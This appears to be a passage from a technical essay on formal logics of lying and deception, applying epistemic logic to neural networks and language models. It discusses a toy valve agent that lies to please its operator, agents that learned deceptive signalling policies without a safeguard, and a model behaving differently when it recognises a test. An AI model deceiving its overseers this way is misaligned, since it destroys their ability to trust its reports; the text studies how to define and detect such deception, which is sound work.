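In ordinary usage, lying involves more than saying something one doesn't believe. In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) draws five conditions for a definition of lying from the philosophical literature. The speaker must make a statement, address it to someone, believe it to be false and intend the listener to believe it. The fifth condition is that the definition must not require the lie to succeed.

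Of the definitions of lying that Heidenreich reviews in modal logic, only one meets all five. It comes from Chiaki Sakama, Martin Caminada and Andreas Herzig (2010):

a says p to b, and B_a not p, and I_a B_b p

where I_a means "a intends that". An earlier definition by Caminada alone leaves out the listener. Another, by Barry O'Neill, requires the speaker to intend only that the listener take the statement for the speaker's real belief.

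The condition on intention excludes jokes. An estate agent who names an absurd price for a flat, expecting the customer to laugh, believes that the price is false but isn't lying. Some philosophers reject the condition because they think it also excludes some lies, such as when a suspect denies a theft that a camera recorded, though he expects nobody to believe him.

Van Ditmarsch leaves intention out on purpose. He compares this to theories of belief revision, which describe how an agent absorbs new information but not why it accepted it. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues suggest representing the intention to be believed with a second relation between worlds, which represents the speaker's preferences. A modeller could choose this relation freely, so the logic would again lack grounding.

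The formula "the agent says p and B not p" leaves out what the report is for, and in the valve example the states don't record it either. Suppose we rename the bit "display jammed", so that the display shows "open" whenever the bit is on. The runs, the local states and the truth of every formula, including this one, stay the same. But we would now say that the agent has a broken display, where before we would have said that it lies to please the operator.

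### Lies that are true, and lies that become true

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote a passage in which Augustine holds that a person lies if he says something true while thinking it false. Dictionaries, by contrast, often define a lie as a false statement.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) models such a case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. In the paper's simplified version, Pablo is a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War whose interrogators want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks that Ramon is at his family's house. He first names Madrid and then, when questioned further, the cemetery. By coincidence, Ramon is at the cemetery, and the interrogators find and kill him.

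Icard and colleagues wrote this as an answer set program, a list of facts and rules from which a solver computes the possible sets of conclusions. The program lists Pablo's beliefs separately from the actual facts. A statement is dishonest if it is not among Pablo's beliefs and false if it is not among the facts. The solver, Clingo, classified "Madrid" as an objective lie, meaning dishonest and false, and "cemetery" as an erroneous lie, meaning dishonest but true. The program also applies several moral theories. A rule based on actual consequences permits the Madrid lie but not the cemetery lie, while a rule that excuses lies to murderers permits both.

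The program cannot represent bluffs, because it treats Pablo as believing that everything outside his list is false. If the valve agent guessed that the valve was open, the program would classify the guess as a lie.

If belief means truth in the normal states, a lie can be true only in an abnormal state, because the liar believes the statement is false. Suppose the valve agent reads "open" and says that its sensor is stuck. It believes that the sensor works, so it is lying, but the statement is true if the sensor is stuck.

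Other lies are false when the speaker tells them and become true as a result. To define them, we need to model what a lie does to the listener. In the announcement logic behind SMCDEL, a truthful announcement of p deletes the worlds where p is false. Treating a lie this way would delete the actual world. Van Ditmarsch therefore keeps all the worlds and removes only the links that lead to worlds where the announced sentence is false, so the listener considers possible only worlds where it was true. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) likewise finds that deleting worlds is not enough to represent lying as a conscious act that keeps beliefs consistent.

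*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) uses this method to study formulas that become true whenever someone falsely announces them. One of these is "p or you believe p". Suppose the valve is closed, the operator has no belief about it, and someone tells her "the valve is open or you believe that it is". The statement is false. She is aware that she has no such belief, so she keeps only the worlds where the valve is open. She now believes that it is open, which makes the statement true although the valve is still closed.

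*Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) classifies formulas by how their truth changes when someone repeats the announcement.

The listener's reply can also make a lie true. In a riddle van Ditmarsch discusses, Anne and Bill each privately hear a natural number, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. This tells Bill that she does not have 0.
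2. Bill can't tell whether she has 2 or 4, but he says that he knows her number. This is a lie.
3. Anne believes him. She thinks he has 1 or 3, and he could know her number only if he had 1. She says that she knows his number, which is an honest mistake.
4. If Anne had 4, she would have seen that Bill was lying. He can therefore infer that she has 2, and his earlier claim is now true.

### What a lie does to a listener's beliefs

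If hearing p removes a listener's links to worlds where p is false, a listener who was already sure that p is false has no links left and believes everything. Van Ditmarsch offers two alternatives, in which the listener either ignores an announcement that contradicts her beliefs or revises her beliefs using a plausibility ranking. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also used the model checker DEMO to analyse Liar's Dice, a game whose rules allow any claim about hidden dice. They assumed that the players, unlike credulous listeners, never believe an announcement.

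In a grounded model, the message becomes part of the operator's local state, so we don't have to remove links. Her beliefs follow from which states she counts as normal. Suppose these are the states where the sensor works and the "please" bit is off. When the agent says that the valve is open, she believes it. But if she has just seen that the valve is closed, no normal state fits both what she saw and what she was told, and she faces the same problem as the credulous listener.

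*Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* takes a different approach to false belief and lists agents that can lie and deceive as an open problem. Its example is a 2025 sketch of a vote in which some people lie about their preferences to influence the others, who cannot know whether they have heard a lie.

### Deceiving without lying

A deceiver causes someone else to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. The part of this that describes states is:

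B_o p and not p and not B_a p

where a is the deceiver and o the person deceived. The agent can bring this about without lying:

- **A misleading truth.** In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent truthfully says that the parquet shines brightly, so that the customer will conclude that it is of high quality.
- **Silence.** Suppose the valve agent must report every "closed" reading, and the reading is never blank. If it reads "closed" and says nothing, an operator who relies on the rule believes that the valve is open. Many philosophers deny that an omission can be a lie. Van Ditmarsch disagrees when everyone knows the rule, as when a muddy child who knows that it is muddy does not step forward.
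- **Staged evidence.** The estate agent can dress as an experienced professional, or the valve agent can switch on a lamp that normally lights up only when the valve is open.

All three agents satisfy "never lies", but a model checker can find these cases by searching for reachable states where the formula for o's false belief holds.

Definitions also differ on whether the belief must be false. *AI Deception* (2025) requires only that it conflict with what the deceiver believes. By that standard, Pablo deceives his interrogators when he names the cemetery, although they come to believe something true. Augustine would say that he deceives them only about himself, because they think he believes what he says. Their false belief is B_q B_p (Ramon is at the cemetery), where q stands for the interrogators and p for Pablo.

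### Who caused the belief, and why

The formula for deception also holds when the agent had nothing to do with the operator's mistake. Heidenreich describes a customer who thinks that an estate agent is an expert only because a friend told him so. The estate agent is wearing a misleading suit, but the suit has not deceived anyone. We can't distinguish this customer from one whom the suit convinced by looking at the beliefs and facts alone.

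An old Chinese story illustrates the same point about true lies. The general Pang Juan saw carvings on a tree at night and lit a torch to read them. The words were "Pang Juan dies under this tree". Enemy troops ambushed him, and he died there. The sentence was false and then became true, but Ågotnes and colleagues point out that he would have died whatever the words were, because the torch gave away his position.

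To decide such cases, we must ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. K and B instead compare situations that look the same to an agent. Several definitions in Heidenreich's review add an operator for "agent a brings it about that", but a formula with this operator is grounded only if something in the system determines what the agent brings about. None of the review's definitions of deception meets all of the philosophical conditions.

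Temporal operators can at least put the events in order. Mousavi and Varshosaz (2018), in *Telling Lies in Process Algebra*, describe protocols in which an action can look different to different agents, and derive beliefs from the resulting runs. In their game, Liar's Coin, player 1 secretly tosses a coin and announces heads or tails, truthfully or not. They leave out intention and write "player 1 can deceive player 2" as a formula that is true if the coin may land tails and player 2 may later believe that it landed heads, or the other way round.

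ATL makes this stronger, since

⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually (B_o p and not p)

means that agent a has a strategy that leads o to a false belief whatever the others do. But an agent can have such a strategy and never use it, or mislead o by accident while pursuing another goal.

Other strategic accounts use hypergames, in which each player may have a different picture of the game, and define deception by its effect on an opponent's choices. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) calls a strategy deceptive if it leads the opponent to depart from the opponent's best response in the true game. The strategy must also avoid moves that the opponent would consider irrational, since these would reveal the deception. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) computes strategies that exploit an opponent's changing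 hypothesis, in time polynomial in the size of the model. Here the modeller has to specify how the opponent forms its hypotheses.

### A causal test for intention

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that covers both intention and cause. The definition applies to causal games, which specify how each variable depends on others and what each agent gains. In one example, a signaller is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only the signaller can see which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees this action and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak.

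The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. A signaller that always defends tells the target nothing, so the target still thinks it 90% likely to be strong and does not attack. The target's best policy is therefore to attack only a signaller that retreats. The weak signaller's points are:

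| Weak signaller's choice | If the target attacks only after a retreat | If the target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat (the honest signal) | 1 | 3 |
| Defend | 2 | 2 |

An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose a different policy were that outcome guaranteed. Comparing the two columns shows that the signaller intends to prevent an attack, because it would choose the honest signal if there were no risk of one.

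Belief also has a behavioural test. An agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false. The target doesn't attack, as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't share this belief, so it deceives the target without making a statement.

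By the same test, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, because it defends whatever its type. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls a belief "unidentifiable" from behaviour in such cases. Under a definition based on local states, the signaller does have this belief, since its type is part of its local state. The behavioural test thus provides a definition of intention but can fail to distinguish a liar from a bluffer.

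Sahbane and colleagues implemented the definition as a program that goes through every setting of a small game and checks whether all the conditions for deception hold. They used it to train agents, starting with a policy known to be honest and replacing it only with a better one in which the program finds no deception. In a second game, the target bets on one of three numbers that only the signaller can see. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it gains more if the target bets on a particular wrong number.

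| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive, best score | deceptive, best score |
| Deception check | best honest policy | best honest policy |
| Removing the signaller's influence on the target during training | best honest policy | learns nothing useful |

The last method fails in the betting game because the signaller can gain only by influencing the target, even when it is honest.

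Both games last a single step, and their best policies are easy to find by hand. Sahbane and colleagues note that checking every setting may become infeasible in larger games. The check also has to start from a policy that someone has established, by other means, to be honest.

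## Local states and runs for a neural network

The definitions of knowledge, belief and lying start from an agent's local state and the system's run space. Both were easy to write down for the valve agent. For a neural network, it isn't obvious which of its states make up the local state or which runs to include.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The text is called the model's context. Most language models are transformers, which process the context in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the last layer's list for the last token determines the probabilities. These calculations use the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which are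 set during training and usually stay the same while people use the model.

| Candidate for the local state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The text in the context | How the model processes the text, and its training |
| All activations | The weights that produced them |
| One layer's activations for the last token | What the other layers hold, and the activations for earlier tokens |
| The weights together with the context | Anything stored outside the model |
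| For an agent with tools: the context, files and logs | The weights, unless the modeller adds them |

For small neural agents, most of an interpreted system already exists. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes agents that take in an observation and a hidden state, a list of numbers kept from the previous step, and compute an action and a new hidden state. The environment's rules allow several next states, and together with the initial states they determine the set of possible paths. Hosseini and colleagues check only temporal formulas about the environment, but their paths could serve as a run space, with the observation and hidden state as the local state. K would then have its usual definition. Their environments are simulated tasks with exact rules, whereas for a model that answers questions about the world, the modeller has to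 invent a much cruder description of the environment.

### A network with two inputs

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and one hidden unit that computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). So h is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the local state is the pair of inputs, the network always knows whether the bits differ. If the local state is h, then when h = 1 the network knows that the bits are equal, because only the input 11 gives that value. When h = 0, the input could be 00, 01 or 10, and the bits differ in only two of these, so the network doesn't know whether they differ.

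| Inputs that can occur | What the network knows when h = 0 | What it knows when h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | not whether the bits differ | the bits are equal |
| 00, 11 | the bits are equal | the bits are equal |
| 01, 11 | the bits differ | the bits are equal |

In the second row, the network again knows the answer, but so would an agent with no local state, because the bits are equal in every run. In the third row, the answer depends on h.

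Enlarging the run space can remove knowledge of plain facts but never add it, as with extra states in model checking. For example, adding 01 and 10 to the second row removes the knowledge that the bits are equal when h = 0.

The rule matters when a researcher tests a language model on a fixed set of prompts. If that set is the run space, the model may count as knowing a fact only because the set leaves out a case where the model has the same local state but the fact is false. Ignorance is easier to establish, because two situations with the same local state, one where p is true and one where it is false, show that the model doesn't know p in either one, in any run space that contains both.

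At the other extreme, a modeller could pair every possible text with every possible state of the world. The prompt "the sensor reads closed" would then also occur when the sensor reads "open", so the model could learn nothing about the plant from any text. A model can know about a valve from its context only if the run space limits which texts occur in which situations, for example because software copies the sensor's reading into the prompt.

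### When the local state is too fine

If the local state is the context, K p holds when p is true at every point in the run space with the same text. The network's processing doesn't affect what it knows, so a trained model and one with random weights know the same things if they receive the same text. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a 2026 paper on workflows built from AI agents, defines what an agent knows by the values on its input wires. By this definition, an agent that ignores its input knows as much as one that uses it.

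Using the activations as the local state would bring the processing back only if the network gave some different texts the same activations, as h does for 00, 01 and 10. For transformers, a theorem largely rules this out. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations for the last token, meaning with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. The theorem covers prompts up to a fixed maximum length and transformers built from smooth operations.

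The proof has three steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights. Because of the particular kind of smoothness involved, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve has no area.
2. Rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Randomly chosen starting weights then miss the set where the prompts collide with probability one.
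3. Show that training doesn't move the weights into that set. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch and bend regions of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all of them at once.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two-input network because max(0, z) is constant for negative z. If we replace it with the smooth function ln(1 + eᶻ), h is about 0.313 for 00, 0.693 for 01 and 10, and 1.313 for 11, so the network always knows whether the bits differ. The inputs 01 and 10 still share a value, but only because x₁ and x₂ have equal weights. If we change the weight of x₂ from 1 to 1.01, h is about 0.698 for 01 and 0.693 for 10, and every input has its own local state.

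Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several language models. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.62. They wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's activations for all its tokens. It tries candidates for the first token until the activations match, then does the same for each later token in turn. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error.

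So with exact arithmetic, using the last token's activations as the local state gives the same knowledge as using the context. But real computers round. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately but stresses that the result concerns idealised real numbers and a finite set of prompts. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at ordinary precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers. The prompts that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together as contexts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding weights to 4 bits, but rounding weights doesn't limit the activations in the same way.

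For long enough prompts, some collisions are certain. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token carries about 15 bits. A list of 4,096 activations with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so prompts of more than about 4,400 tokens outnumber the possible lists. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to bound how many different texts a transformer of finite precision can produce from prompts of a given length. A single early token may also affect the activations less in a long context. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), the share of attention that a fixed transformer can give to any one token at position j is at most of order 1/j.

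But a collision between two prompts removes knowledge of p only if both prompts are in the run space and p is true for one and false for the other. Most long strings of tokens are gibberish, and the modeller can leave them out of the run space. Where rounding removes knowledge, the loss depends on the number format, so rounding is a poor way to represent what the network's processing ignores.

### Facts learned in training

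The context also leaves out what a model learned in training. Let p be "this make of valve closes clockwise". The prompt doesn't mention p, but the training data included the manufacturer's manual.

| Run space | Local state | Does the model know p? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every run, p always true | any | yes |
| Same weights in every run, p varies | weights and context | no |
| Manual always correct, and training on it fixes the weights | context | no |
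| Manual always correct, and training on it fixes the weights | weights and context | yes |
| As in the last row, but the manual may be misprinted | weights and context | no |

If the weights are the same in every run, the definition is useless for p. If p is true in all runs, every agent knows it, including an untrained network and the valve agent. If p varies without affecting the context, p is false in some run with the same weights and context, so the model never knows p, however reliably it answers questions about these valves.

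To describe learned knowledge, the runs have to start before training and include different worlds. In each run, the valve closes one way or the other, the manual describes it, training on the manual produces the weights, and the model then receives a prompt. The prompt is the same in both worlds, so the local state must include the weights to differ between them.

Random starting weights make even this difficult. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step moves it halfway towards a target, which is +1 if the manual says "clockwise" and −1 if it says "anticlockwise". Starting from 0, ten steps towards +1 bring the weight to 1023/1024, or about 0.999. Starting from 2,046, ten steps towards −1 give exactly the same weight. So if training may start from any number, the final weight doesn't determine whether p is true, and the model doesn't know p. If the starting weight comes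 from the standard normal distribution, a start near 2,046 is so unlikely that p is practically certain given the final weight. The modeller can exclude extreme starts from the run space, or replace K with a degree of belief.

The modeller also has to say what the training data would have been if p were false. This is easy if only one manual would be different. But if p is "Paris is the capital of France", a large part of the training text would be different, and nobody can say exactly how. For an invented fact, a researcher could train some copies of a small model on texts where the fact is true and others on texts where it is false, and use these as the runs.

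Including the weights can also make the local state too fine again. A single mention of a fact may change many weights slightly. If those changes are enough to establish that p is true, p counts as known under K, even if the model can never use them to answer a question.

### Coarser local states

The modeller can bring the network's processing back into the definition by treating some different states as the same. Suppose the two-input network has a second hidden unit, g = x₁ + x₂, and its output is y = g − 2h, with h as originally defined.

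| Input | h | g | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

One option is to use the network's output as its local state, which groups situations by behaviour. Since y = 1 exactly when the bits differ, the network always knows whether they do. If we change the output to y = h, then when y = 0 the network no longer knows whether the bits differ, although the value of g still determines this.

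For a language model, the exact output is again too fine. The step from activations to probabilities is also smooth, so different prompts should normally give different probabilities, if only in distant decimal places. Outputs can also reveal a lot about a prompt in practice. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments where a prompt biased a model, for example towards a certain animal, and the model then responded to unrelated inputs. The paper's method approximately recovered the prompt from these responses.

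The modeller therefore has to ignore small differences, and any way of doing this is partly arbitrary. Suppose two situations count as the same if the probability of the token "open" differs by at most 0.05. Then 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.58. This isn't an equivalence relation, so the introspection principles can fail. Sorting probabilities into fixed bands avoids this, but then 0.499 and 0.501 may fall into different bands while 0.501 and 0.549 share one. The modeller could also look only at the most probable token, but this ignores how probable that token is.

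He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, face a similar choice when they want several copies of an AI agent to agree without holding identical texts. They compare states by the actions a safety policy permits. In one version, the copies must choose equivalent actions. In another, they must agree only on which safety-critical actions are permissible, and in a third, the permissible actions may differ up to some limit. He and Yu leave the choice to whoever deploys the system.

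Grouping by output causes a more serious problem for the study of lying. The agent that always says "open" to please the operator has the same output whether it reads "closed" or "open". If its output is its local state, it doesn't know or believe that the valve is closed, so it can't be lying. The modeller could add the answers the agent would give to follow-up questions to the local state, but this separates the two cases only if the agent would answer some question differently in each.

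The modeller can also choose a component of the network as the local state. In the table, the value of g determines whether the bits differ and the value of h doesn't, so whether the network knows this depends on which unit the modeller picks. In a language model, the component might be one layer or a combination of activations that seems to represent a particular fact. Researchers often test such a proposal by running the network on two inputs, copying the component's value from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as expected.

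This test is too easy to pass if the modeller may extract the component with any function, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can then match any network to any algorithm. One of the assumptions is that different inputs give different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues prove for transformers. In an experiment, Sutter and colleagues obtained a perfect score with randomly initialised language models on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. Allowing only linear functions avoids the problem, but networks may not store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between simple functions and accurate ones.

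Logicians who interpret networks directly have the same difficulty. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, treat each neuron as a basic fact, so a network state stands for all the possible worlds that agree with its neurons. They note that without a principled mapping, every network represents every body of logical knowledge. An interpreted system prevents this because its run space determines what a component's value implies about the world, but the modeller still has to choose the component.

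A third option keeps only the differences that later layers use. Two values of a component count as the same if swapping them, with everything else unchanged, never affects the output. With y = h, swapping any two values of g never changes the output, so g drops out of the local state, and when h = 0 the network doesn't know whether the bits differ. With y = g − 2h, all three values of g remain distinct.

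This seems the best of the three, because a difference that nothing later uses can't influence what the network does, but it still requires choices. In a smooth network, almost every difference has some tiny effect on the output, so the modeller again needs a tolerance. A swap can also produce a combination that no run contains, such as g = 0 with h = 1, and the modeller must decide whether the network's response to it counts. A detail in the context may also have no effect on the next token but determine the token 500 positions later, so the result depends on how far ahead the modeller looks.

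### Random sampling and shortened contexts

A program usually draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities and adds it to the context. We can treat the draw as part of the environment. Then a model that gives "open" a probability of 90% and "closed" 10% doesn't know which word will come next. If we instead count the random number generator as part of the model's local state, and the generator's stored number determines the next draw, the model does know.

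Sampling also affects what the model can learn from its own notes. The standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the run space includes runs in which the sensor reads "closed" and the model writes "the sensor read open". If the original reading then disappears from the context, the model doesn't know what it was, even if its note is correct. Many programs apply a cutoff outside the network and never draw tokens below a certain probability. If this removes every run with a mistaken note, the model does know the reading from its note.

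A model can accept only a limited amount of text, so programs that run long tasks drop or summarise older parts of the context, and readings are lost. He and Yu call this loss of evidence that later decisions still need "context amnesia". If the local state is the present context, the semantics is observational, with a long observation. Once an early "closed" reading is gone, the model, like the valve agent without memory, no longer knows what that reading showed about the sensor. Under perfect recall it would still count as knowing this, although the reading is no longer an input to its calculations.

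He and Yu propose storing the raw evidence in a log that programs can add to but not change. The agent's summaries and conclusions go in a separate record, with links to the evidence behind them. If the local state includes all stored files, the agent knows what is in files it has never opened. It is more natural to count a file as part of the environment until its text enters the context, because only then can the model process it. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually K_a p can express that agent a is able to find out p, for example by opening the log and rereading the old sensor value.

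## Belief in a neural network: whether it can be grounded and checked

The definitions of belief for the valve agent used its local state, the run space, and a choice of which situations count as normal or likely. They don't mention how the agent works inside, so they might also apply to a neural network. The case for applying them has five premises:

1. A network is a system with definite states.
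2. The facts in question are true or false in each run.
3. Some choice of local state is neither trivial nor arbitrary.
4. Something determines what belief adds to information, so that beliefs can be false.
5. A program can check the resulting formulas.

There is a good case that belief can be grounded and checked in a small controller in a simulated environment, although someone still has to choose what counts as normal. This is harder for a language model, because the facts its beliefs would be about have clear truth values mainly in staged situations, and the verifiers described below handle only far smaller networks.

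### Definite states

For a given input, every activation in a trained network has a definite value. One objection is that people rarely deal with a single network. A service may switch between models, add hidden instructions to the context, or run on different chips. Rounding can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the same text can produce slightly different activations.

These variations make the system larger, but its states are still definite. The modeller can include the choice of model, the instructions and the rounding in the global state, and must then decide which of them belong to the agent.

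A language model can also write as a character, such as a fictional engineer who insists that a valve is open. The character may believe this without the network believing it. A definition of belief based on the network's states applies only to the network.

### Facts that are true or false in each run

Language models write about all kinds of subjects, including questions like whether a plan is fair, where modellers have no agreed way to label the states. A fact learned in training also raises the question, discussed in the last section, of what the training text would have been if it were false.

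An experimenter can avoid both problems by using only facts under their control. For example, a program can choose the valve's position at random, put the sensor's reading into the prompt, and record the true position, so the fact has a truth value in every run. But the results cover only those runs, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real plant.

### A local state that is neither trivial nor arbitrary

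As the last section showed, the context is too fine-grained to serve as the local state, and coarser alternatives depend on a tolerance or a choice of component. The philosopher John Searle raised a more radical worry when he claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, because some mapping pairs the wall's states with the program's. D'Avila Garcez and Odense see the same problem in neural networks. For instance, a unit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true, but "or" if 0 means true.

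A run space prevents this, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not change K. The modeller still has to choose how finely to group the states, as a tiny monitor with two inputs shows. Input r is 1 if the reading is "open" and 0 if it is "closed", and input b is 1 if the "please the operator" bit is on. Two hidden units compute u = r and v = max(0, b − r), and the monitor reports "open" if u + v is 1.

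| Reading | Bit | u | v | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open" | off | 1 | 0 | "open" |
| "open" | on | 1 | 0 | "open" |
| "closed" | on | 0 | 1 | "open" |
| "closed" | off | 0 | 0 | "closed" |

A sensor never reads "closed" when the valve is open. So if the local state is the pair (u, v), the monitor knows that the valve is closed when the pair is (0, 1), but it reports "open". If the local state contains only the differences that affect the report, the first three rows merge. The monitor then has no belief about the valve in any of them, and its report is a bluff.

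Now suppose a second output starts a pump when u = 1. The difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) affects the pump, so that difference stays in the local state and the report in the third row is again a lie. This is reasonable, because the monitor now uses its information about the valve for something besides the report.

An analyst can also repeat a check with several tolerances. If the verdict is the same for every tolerance between 0.01 and 0.1, it depends little on the choice of tolerance. If the verdict changes at 0.05, the analyst should report that too.

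### What belief adds to information

In the state (0, 1), the monitor knows that the valve is closed, so its report is a lie under any definition of belief in which agents believe what they know. This conclusion doesn't require specifying which runs are normal. The definitions differ when the reading is "open", because the sensor may be stuck.

| Definition | What the monitor believes when u = 1 | What someone has to measure | What someone has to assume |
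|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in normal runs | the valve is open | which situations produce each local state | which runs are normal |
| Degree of belief | the valve is open, with degree 99% | how often the fact is true in each local state | how likely each run is, and which similar states to pool |
| Algorithmic readout | whatever the readout returns | its accuracy, and whether the network uses what it reads | which readout counts, and which situations to train it on |
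| Decoded sentences | nothing about the valve, unless "the sensor works" is among them | whether the sentences change with the activations and match the facts | what the sentences mean, and that the decoder adds nothing |

Training may determine which runs count as normal. If the monitor was trained in a simulator whose sensors never stick, an engineer can define the normal runs as those the simulator can produce. This is less arbitrary than having a modeller list them. But it doesn't work well for a language model, whose training text includes fiction, mistakes and manuals for many kinds of valves.

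Under this definition, the network also has beliefs that depend on nothing inside it. The monitor counts as believing that the sensor works, although none of its units represents the sensor's condition, and an untrained network would count as believing it too. This belief could be called a tacit assumption, like a person's assumption that the floor will hold, but the monitor's behaviour supports that interpretation only if the monitor treats the sensor's reading as reliable. An untrained network may ignore the reading.

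A degree of belief is calculated from probabilities instead of a list of normal runs. With a valve that is open half the time and a sensor that sticks in 1% of runs, the degree of belief is again 99%. A language model almost never returns to exactly the same activations, so most states would occur only once and their estimates would be 0% or 100%. Researchers have to pool similar states, and the rule for pooling them affects the result.

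For an algorithmic readout, a researcher typically trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the network's activations. The definition of algorithmic knowledge has the agent run the algorithm, but here the researcher runs it, so the probe may extract information that the network never uses. Copying activations between runs, as in the last section, can reveal when this happens.

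Training a probe to give true answers has a more basic problem. Suppose the network also receives the signal from the maintenance lamp but ignores it. A probe trained on all situations could use the lamp to tell when the sensor is stuck, and would then correct the network's mistakes instead of revealing them. A probe trained only on situations with a working sensor would answer "open" whenever u = 1, even when the sensor is stuck and the valve is closed, so it can show a false belief. But in choosing that training data, the researcher has decided which situations count as normal.

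A decoder could instead translate the activations into sentences and use them as a belief base. In the state (0, 1), it might return "the reading is 'closed'" and "the operator wants to hear 'open'". An analyst can then look for reports that contradict the base, even if the base is inconsistent. However, a decoder that is a language model may produce plausible sentences from its own training. Researchers can check for this by applying the same method to a network with random weights, and by testing whether the sentences track facts that the experimenter varies. The second test again needs a set of runs in which those facts have truth values.

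### Mapping network states to sets of interpretations

d'Avila Garcez and Odense propose a general framework for describing what a network believes. Their definition has three parts:

- An encoding map assigns to each network state a set of interpretations, which are possible worlds in the logician's sense.
- The stable states are those in which the network settles. For a feed-forward network, which computes its output in one pass, these are the pairs of inputs and outputs.
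- An aggregation function combines the sets for all the stable states into one set, which represents the network's beliefs.

The network is a model of a body of sentences if the combined set of worlds isn't empty and every world in it satisfies those sentences. In one example, two neurons stand for the facts A and B. Wherever the network starts, it ends up alternating between both neurons being 1 and both being 0. The union of the two states' sets of worlds contains the worlds in which A and B have the same truth value, so the network's belief is "A if and only if B". The intersection is empty because A and B are both true in one set and both false in the other.

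Intersection is the right choice for a network that takes two images of digits and outputs whether the first digit is smaller. Each input with its output determines one fact about one pair of images, and together these facts determine the answer for every pair. The resulting beliefs describe the network's whole input–output behaviour and, unlike the valve agent's beliefs, don't change from moment to moment.

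Once someone has chosen the map and the aggregation function, the framework determines which sentences the network's beliefs imply and whether those beliefs are consistent. It can also measure how closely a network satisfies a set of rules. Suppose three output neurons assign probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 to the facts Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The network then satisfies "Y₁ and Y₂ and not Y₃" to degree 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

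The framework doesn't specify which map to use, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense say nobody has yet produced general conditions for a suitable one. They also leave open how to encode modal logics, such as epistemic logic, especially when the relation between worlds may be learned.

The assumption that hidden units have no meaning of their own also makes lying difficult to study, because the map then depends only on the visible neurons. Applied to the monitor's output, such a map makes the monitor believe that the valve is open whenever it reports "open", so the monitor can be wrong but can't lie. To represent the lie, the modeller would have to include the hidden units u and v in the map and say what they mean.

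A run space can provide such a map by assigning each local state the global states in which it occurs. For example, the state (0, 1) corresponds to a closed valve and a working sensor. K and B then have their usual definitions, and the modeller no longer chooses the meaning of each state separately.

### What verifiers have checked about neural agents

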